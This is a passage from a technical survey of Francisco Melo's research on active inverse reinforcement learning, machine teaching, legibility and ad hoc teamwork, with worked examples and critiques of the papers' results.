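Melo and Lopes nevertheless assumed the exact error rate, 0.1, in their experiments. They also included the true reward among the 500 candidates, although a real learner has no guarantee that the person's goal is on its list. Many states had several best actions, which the main theorem excludes. The experiments therefore show how the algorithm behaves in favourable conditions, but they do not test the bound. In a driving simulation with 16,875 states, the learner identified the right candidate after about 10 questions. In the trap world,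 a 900-cell maze with rooms that are hard to leave, it took about 20. Melo and Lopes suggested that the smaller problem was harder because its reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, so many of the similarly sparse alternatives led to the same actions in large parts of the maze.

Melo and Lopes compared GBS-IRL with two other methods. Query-by-committee, from Judah and colleagues (2011), treats the candidates as voters and requests a demonstration where the entropy of their votes is highest. It performed about as well as GBS-IRL in the large structured problems but fell further behind in random ones as the number of actions grew. Expected myopic gain, which Cohn, Durfee and Singh adapted to such questions in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), selects the question whose answer is expected to most improve the learner's policy. GBS-IRL was slightly more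 accurate in small random problems, though this hardly affected how well the learned policies performed. Expected myopic gain took many times longer to compute, so they left it out of the larger tests.

Melo and Lopes also let the person state the reward of a cell instead of the best action. In a 19 × 10 grid with a reward only at the goal, this worked poorly, though slightly better when the learner chose which cells to ask about. If any of the 190 cells could be the goal, an answer of "zero" rules out only one. When they used reward shaping to spread information about the goal across the grid, learning was extremely fast even with random questions.

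### Questions that take the stakes into account

If a wrong action in the table's example loses 0.1 units of reward in state A and 10 in state B, the 2009 rule still asks about A. Cohn and colleagues objected that reducing doubt about the policy is only a proxy for acting well, since some mistakes are harmless and some states are rarely reached. For each possible answer, expected myopic gain measures how much better the learner's revised policy would be than its present one, starting from its current state, and weights that gain by the answer's probability.

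Expected gain is, by construction, the best rule when only one question remains. Over five questions in a 441-cell puddle world, the results depended on the discount factor. At 0.2, the 2009 rule was no better than random questions because it asked about places too far away to matter. At 0.9, expected gain did better on the second to fourth questions. At 0.99, the 2009 rule did better on the fourth and fifth, and at 0.999 expected gain did better again because it concentrated on the area around the goal. The 2009 rule was also about 200 times faster per candidate question. In a driving task, Cohn and colleagues therefore used the 2009 rule to rank 16 random questions, then used the remaining time to evaluate the most promising ones by expected gain. With limited time for a single question, this combination did at least as well as either rule alone.

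Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added that the 2009 rule has no meaningful stopping point, because low entropy does not show how badly the learner could still perform. Their learner computes how much its current best policy would lose from each starting state under every sampled reward. It then asks about the state where the 95th percentile of these losses is highest, and stops when that figure falls below a chosen limit. In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, this reduced the loss faster than the 2009 rule.

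The percentile covers everything that could go wrong after the starting state, so it can lead the risk-aware rule to request a demonstration in the wrong state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a state with a small unresolved choice always leads to a state with a large one. With a discount factor above 0.8, the rule selects the first state because its percentile includes the large risk later on the same path.

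They also give a counterexample to the 2009 rule. In one state, the best action is certain because its reward is either 5 or 7 and the alternative earns 1. In another, the best action is in doubt. They calculate an entropy of 1 bit for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the learner would ask for a demonstration in the first, where it already knows what to do. But their calculation leaves out the rule's bins. With η = 2, and if the actions differ only in reward, the best action's probability in the first state is about 0.9997 or 0.99999. Both values fall in the same bin unless there are nearly 3,000 bins, so the rule as published would give the first state an entropy of zero and ask for a demonstration in the second.

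The objection does hold for smaller gaps. If the best action leads by 0.5 or 2, its probability is 73% or 98%, and with ten bins these fall into different bins. Even then, the objection applies only if the sampled policies are those of a noisy expert, and Lopes and colleagues did not specify whether they are. Cohn and colleagues took them to be optimal policies, which would all agree on the action.

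Bajgar and colleagues choose the question that should reveal most about whether the learner's current action in each state is good enough. In 8 × 8 grids, this gave lower losses than the 2009 rule and about the same losses as the risk-aware one. They also bound the expected number of questions and call this the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. GBS-IRL, which they do not cite, had a guarantee twelve years earlier, but it assumed a simpler noise model and covered choosing the right candidate rather than the size of the remaining loss. The newer bound is very loose. For ten states, two actions, η = 2, a discount of 0.9, a tolerated loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.1 million questions.

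### Larger problems and different worlds

All these methods assume that the learner knows how the world works and can ask about any state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes neither assumption. Its learner explores an unfamiliar environment and goes where its estimate of the reward is most uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends active queries beyond small tables of states by approximating the posterior over Q-values. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the learner chose among 100 starting states and received ten steps of demonstration from each one it picked. The risk-aware rule and a rule that maximises information about the reward both did substantially better than random choice, the only alternative in that test.

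Asking more questions in one world does not resolve the ambiguity that Lopes and colleagues set aside. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the world in which the expert demonstrates. The learner favours worlds that reveal parts of the reward about which it has little evidence. In a set of 100 mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way did as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert in these experiments values randomness, so it wanders evenly when it can reach no goal, which shows that the reachable cells all have the same reward. Choosing among worlds gave no advantage when they all revealed the same information.

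### Uptake in alignment research

Some later researchers connected active IRL with AI safety, which the 2009 paper does not discuss. Brown and colleagues present their method as part of efforts to make AI systems safe, and use the 2009 algorithm as a baseline. Bajgar and colleagues start from Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. They credit Lopes, Melo and Montesano with introducing active IRL, but replace their rule with a new one and compare the two. In an earlier related paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ondrej Bajgar acknowledges support from several organisations concerned with AI safety, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

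Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, also choose questions to learn what a person wants, but they ask an AI system's designer to compare reward functions rather than show an action. They present their method as an extension of inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one the designer intended. Their method is therefore better read as parallel to the 2009 algorithm than as derived from it.

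## Teaching other learners and working with unknown teammates

An active learner chooses questions for a person to answer. In machine teaching, the machine instead knows the target and chooses as few examples as possible to teach it to a learner. To choose them well, it needs a model of how the learner learns. An agent that joins an unfamiliar team likewise needs a model of its teammates. Melo has worked on both problems, which are difficult because these models may be wrong.

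### Correcting a wrong model of the learner

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, studied a learner that estimates an average from examples. The learner starts with a guess μ₀ that counts as much as w examples, and it takes the weighted average of this guess and whatever it sees. To bring it to the target μ* in one step, the teacher shows

x = μ* + w(μ* − μ₀).

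Suppose the target is a monthly rent of $1,000 and the learner starts at $700 with w = 1. The teacher cancels the learner's error by showing a rent above the target, $1,300, because the average of $700 and $1,300 is $1,000.

If the teacher wrongly believes that the learner starts at $900, it shows $1,100, which only brings the learner to $900. The teacher assumes the learner has reached $1,000 and shows that amount from then on. After nine examples, the learner is still $20 short. Melo, Guerra and Lopes proved that if the teacher is wrong about the starting guess, the weight the learner gives it, or both, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

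An interactive teacher asks for the learner's current estimate before each example, so it doesn't have to guess the starting point. Asking also helps when the teacher is wrong about how much weight the learner gives its starting guess. If that guess counts as three examples and the teacher assumes it counts as one, the interactive teacher cuts a $300 error to $20 in three examples, while a teacher that asks only at the start leaves an error of $100.

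Interaction can increase the error at first if the teacher overestimates the weight of the learner's initial guess. If the guess counts as one example and the teacher assumes five, the second example would be a rent of minus $2,600, and the error would grow from $300 to $800 by that point. The interactive teacher then does worse than the non-interactive one until the seventh example. The paper's result that interaction is faster applies to the long run and assumes that the noise in the learner's answers fades over time. Late in the process, each new example transfers almost all the noise in the last answer to the learner, so an error would remain if the answers stayed noisy.

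In a simulation, the interactive teacher needed four examples to reach the error that the non-interactive one reached after 20. Melo, Guerra and Lopes then tested 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average rent of a one-bedroom apartment in three unnamed US cities. The averages were $500, $1,000 and $1,500. In each round a student guessed and then saw an example, stopping after 30 rounds or once the guess was within $50. For 22 students, the teacher used every guess to choose the next example, which was never below $100. Another 20 saw random rents, and the remaining 20 had a teacher that used only their first three guesses.

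All three groups learned the averages by the end, but the interactive group had smaller errors. Its advantage over both random examples (p = 0.00004) and the non-interactive teacher (p = 0.03) was significant after eight rounds, and still significant after 30. The non-interactive teacher's results were closer to those of random examples than to those of the interactive teacher, so a wrong model of the student had removed much of the benefit of choosing examples. The study presented every example as a real rent, although the interactive teacher's figures were made up. Made-up figures work for teaching an average, but they could leave students with a false idea of how much rents vary.

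### One demonstration for several learners

Learners in the same class may share a goal but need different actions to reach it. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) gives the example of people learning to brush their teeth, one of whom can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. It also gives the example of addition, where one pupil can remember the carried digit but another should write it down.

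Lopes and Melo consider learners that use IRL but have different transition probabilities. A learner uses a demonstration to infer state values under which each demonstrated action is better than the alternatives by a fixed margin. They conclude that one demonstration can teach two learners only if both have the same optimal policy for the target reward.

This is correct if the demonstration covers every state, but too strict if it doesn't. Suppose two robots see someone turn left at a fork, where left leads to a charging dock and right to a ditch with no way out. Both infer that the dock is better than the ditch. At the dock, the first robot stays in place by pressing button A and the second by pressing button B, and the wrong button sends either one into the ditch. Their optimal policies differ, but each can work out which button to press, so the same demonstration teaches both. Lopes and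 Melo use essentially this construction to prove another theorem in the paper, that an incomplete demonstration can lead two learners to different policies. They present this as a negative result, but here the robots need different policies. A common demonstration fails when it has to include a state in which the learners need different actions, or when it leaves out something that one of them cannot infer.

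Their algorithm shows the whole class the examples that suit every learner and gives each learner the rest individually. They measured effort as the number of demonstrated examples divided by the number of states. In random problems with 5 to 20 states, the algorithm taught both learners perfectly with an effort of 1.17, against 1.67 for separate lessons. Effort fell only slightly for brushing teeth, from 0.9 to 0.8, and did not fall for addition. Giving both toothbrushing learners a demonstration designed for one of them lost 4% of the achievable value on average in one case and 50% in the other. To use the algorithm, the teacher must know each learner's transition probabilities exactly.

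### Teaching from one attempt at a time

Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, studied a teacher that knows less about how its learner learns. It knows the true reward and the transition probabilities, which are the same for both, but not the learner's policy or how the learner updates it. In each round the teacher does three things:

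1. It chooses a starting state and watches the learner make one attempt from there. The choice follows a version of Brown and colleagues' risk-aware rule for active IRL.
2. It applies IRL to the attempt, to estimate what the learner currently believes the reward to be.
3. It shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of probability under the optimal policy to probability under the learner's estimated policy. This favours behaviour that is right but that the learner would be unlikely to produce.

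Ordinary IRL assumes that all the evidence comes from one fixed policy, but a learner's policy changes as the learner improves. The teacher therefore starts each new estimate from the previous one and fits it to the latest attempt alone. When choosing a starting state, the teacher also considers older attempts, but gives each one 0.4 times the weight of the one after it, so an attempt from three rounds ago counts for about 6% as much as the latest.

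The test was a driving simulation with 40 short two-lane roads. The penalty was 10 for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for hitting a car and 1 for driving over a stone. The simulated learner started with random preferences and adjusted them a little after each demonstration. It copied actions by looking one step ahead and did not plan for a reward, so the teacher's model of it was wrong, as it would be for a human learner. The table gives the number of rounds, averaged over 16 runs, before the learner's loss fell to each level.

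| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Standard active and IRL methods | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Adapted IRL, random starting states | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Adapted IRL, chosen starting states | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Full knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Modelling a changing learner as fixed worked worse than not modelling it at all. Most of the eventual gain came from estimating the learner's policy and choosing demonstrations based on that estimate. Choosing the starting states saved five or six rounds early on, but only three of the 49 rounds needed to reach the lowest loss.

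### Making a goal easy to infer

A teacher selects demonstrations for a learner, but an agent can also act so that observers can infer its goal while it works. Melo's research on this, known as legibility, includes the paper *Guess What I'm Doing*. Legibility reverses IRL, because the agent knows its reward and looks for actions that would lead an observer to infer it.

Suppose a robot is heading for either a left door or a right door. Walking straight ahead has a Q-value of 9 for either goal. Veering left has a Q-value of 8.5 for the left door and 7 for the right, and these values are reversed for veering right. An observer who uses the noisy-demonstrator model with η = 1, and initially considers both doors equally likely, learns nothing from a step straight ahead. If the robot veers left, the observer gives the left door a probability of 82%. A robot heading for the left door therefore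 gives up 0.5 units of value to make its goal clearer. As in teaching, this depends on the observer reasoning as the robot expects.

### Planning apart and coordinating where necessary

If agents belong to the same team from the start, their designer can plan for them jointly, but the problem grows quickly. Two robots with 100 positions and five actions each have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions, so a joint Q-function has 250,000 entries. Most of those entries are unnecessary if the robots interfere with each other only at one doorway.

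Matthijs Spaan and Melo used this idea in interaction-driven Markov games (2008), and Melo developed it further with Manuela Veloso in their work on sparse interactions. The agents plan separately except in the few states where they affect one another. In the example, two separate Q-functions need 1,000 entries in total. If the doorway involves ten joint positions, coordinating there adds 250 entries. This approach reduces the number of entries only if interactions are rare and the agents can recognise where they occur. If the robots shared a battery, every move by one would affect the other, so they could do little of their planning separately.

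### Inferring a teammate's task

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with teammates without having trained with them or agreed on a protocol. Earlier research mostly assumed that the agent knew the task. Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates’ task*, removed this assumption. Their agent has a list of candidate tasks, each a table of payoffs for every combination of actions. It sees its teammate's actions but never a payoff. It assumes that the teammate knows the task and chooses the best reply to the agent's recent actions.

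As Melo and Sardinha note, this is close to IRL, except that the observer also takes part and its actions change what the teammate does. Their simpler method uses each candidate task to predict the teammate's next action and lowers the weight of candidates that predict badly. It then chooses the newcomer's action by a weighted vote. Over n rounds with K candidates, its expected number of wrong predictions exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √((n/2) ln K). For 100 rounds, that limit is about 9 extra mistakes with five candidates and 14 with fifty. The bound takes the history of play as given, so it ignores the newcomer's influence on its teammate. The second method treats the task as a hidden part of the state and plans ahead, which accounts for this influence but needs far more computation.

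An agent can predict its teammate well without having identified the right task. In one experiment, two agents bought parts for a computer package. One had to buy a screen panel and the other a motherboard, preferably from the same supplier. They earned $6 per cycle in the best arrangement and $4 if they swapped roles. One of them was a newcomer that didn't know which of two specialised agents it had replaced. After about ten cycles, a newcomer using the simpler method predicted its teammate perfectly, yet it was as likely to settle on the $4 arrangement as on the $6 one. It earned about $506 over 100 cycles, compared with $571 for the planning method.

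Melo and Sardinha attribute the result to the planner identifying the task and steering its teammate towards the better arrangement. That can't explain the result when the teammate replies only to the newcomer's last purchase, because its best reply is then the same under both tasks and doesn't reveal which one is true. If both tasks are equally likely, no newcomer can then expect more than $5 per cycle. Perhaps the true task was the same in every run and the planner's default role happened to suit it. If the teammate instead replied to the last two purchases, the newcomer could identify the task by buying each part once from the second supplier, because the teammate's best reply would then be the part it specialises in.

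In random two-action games, increasing the number of candidate tasks from 5 to 50 caused no clear decline in payoff for either method. The planner became impractical with more than four actions per agent, so Melo and Sardinha recommend the simpler method for many larger problems.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

A robot may not see its teammate's actions or much beyond its immediate surroundings. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, developed a method called ATPO for this case. The agent starts with a set of candidate models, each covering one combination of task and teammate, including how the world changes and what the agent should expect to observe. Under each model, the agent tracks where everything probably is. It raises the probability of the models that predicted its latest observation well, and chooses its action by mixing the models'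 best policies in proportion to the models' probabilities.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 11 simulated domains with 32 trials each. Five of the domains were navigation maps from earlier research on sparse interactions, including Melo's with Veloso. On average, the correct model became the most probable after five steps, and its probability reached about 90% after 20. In an open grid where two agents had to reach two goals, ATPO scored 86.5. An agent that knew the right model scored 93.4, and one that picked a candidate at random at every step scored 39.9.

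ATPO achieved at least 84% of the possible improvement over random actions in every domain, but identifying the task or teammate may not always have helped. On one map, an agent that picked candidates at random matched ATPO's 99.5%. In Overcooked, a cooking game where the agent must adapt to different cooks, picking at random did slightly better, at 87% against 84%, though scores varied widely between trials. Someone must also write each model by hand, and computing a policy for the largest map, with 4,831 states, took about 12 hours.

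*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced the handwritten models with a neural network. The agent first practises with each known team and task, learning a policy for each and recording its own actions and observations. The network learns from these records to recognise the team and task, and the agent again mixes its policies according to the network's probabilities. This allowed tests with up to 970,200 states, in which the agent saw only a 5 × 5 area around itself.

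In the larger version of a game where predators trap a moving prey, the agent's team needed 26 steps on average when both team and task were unknown to the agent. The original team needed 25, and a team with a randomly acting member needed 353. When only the task was unknown, the agent's team needed 79 steps, more than six times the original team's 12. The paper's normalised score makes this result look close to the original team's, at 0.85 out of 1, because it compares both with random actions, which took 458 steps. The network recognised tasks sooner than teams, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the task harms performance more than uncertainty about the team.

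### When the right candidate is missing

The tests of all four methods included the true task and teammate among the candidates. If the true task or teammate is missing, the agent can become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a teammate goes left 70% of the time, and the agent's only candidates go left 90% and 20% of the time. After seven moves to the left and three to the right, the agent gives the 90% candidate a probability of nearly 99%. More observations make it more certain, because the probabilities only compare the candidates with each other and don't measure how well any of them fits.

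The harm from a wrong belief depends on how the agent uses it. A slightly wrong estimate of how often a teammate goes left may not matter, but the wrong task could lead the agent to work against its team. Melo and Sardinha's planner also assumes that teammates never make mistakes, so a single action that is not a best reply under any candidate task reduces every probability to zero, and the update has no valid result. Their simpler method only lowers the weights, so it can continue, but it still has to choose among the tasks on its list. The neural network in the 2025 work likewise divides all of its probability among the teams and tasks used in training. An agent could instead check how well its best candidate predicts new observations, and ask for help or act cautiously when the fit is poor.

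Ribeiro and colleagues say their 2025 method doesn't cover entirely new teammates or tasks. For new teams, they point to TEAMSTER, a 2023 method from the same group that adapts by continually updating a model of the world. But TEAMSTER requires access to the full state and its teammates' actions, which the later methods were designed to work without. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies the same problem in language models, using a benchmark in which agents must adapt to each other through ordinary language, without shared training or an agreed way of communicating.
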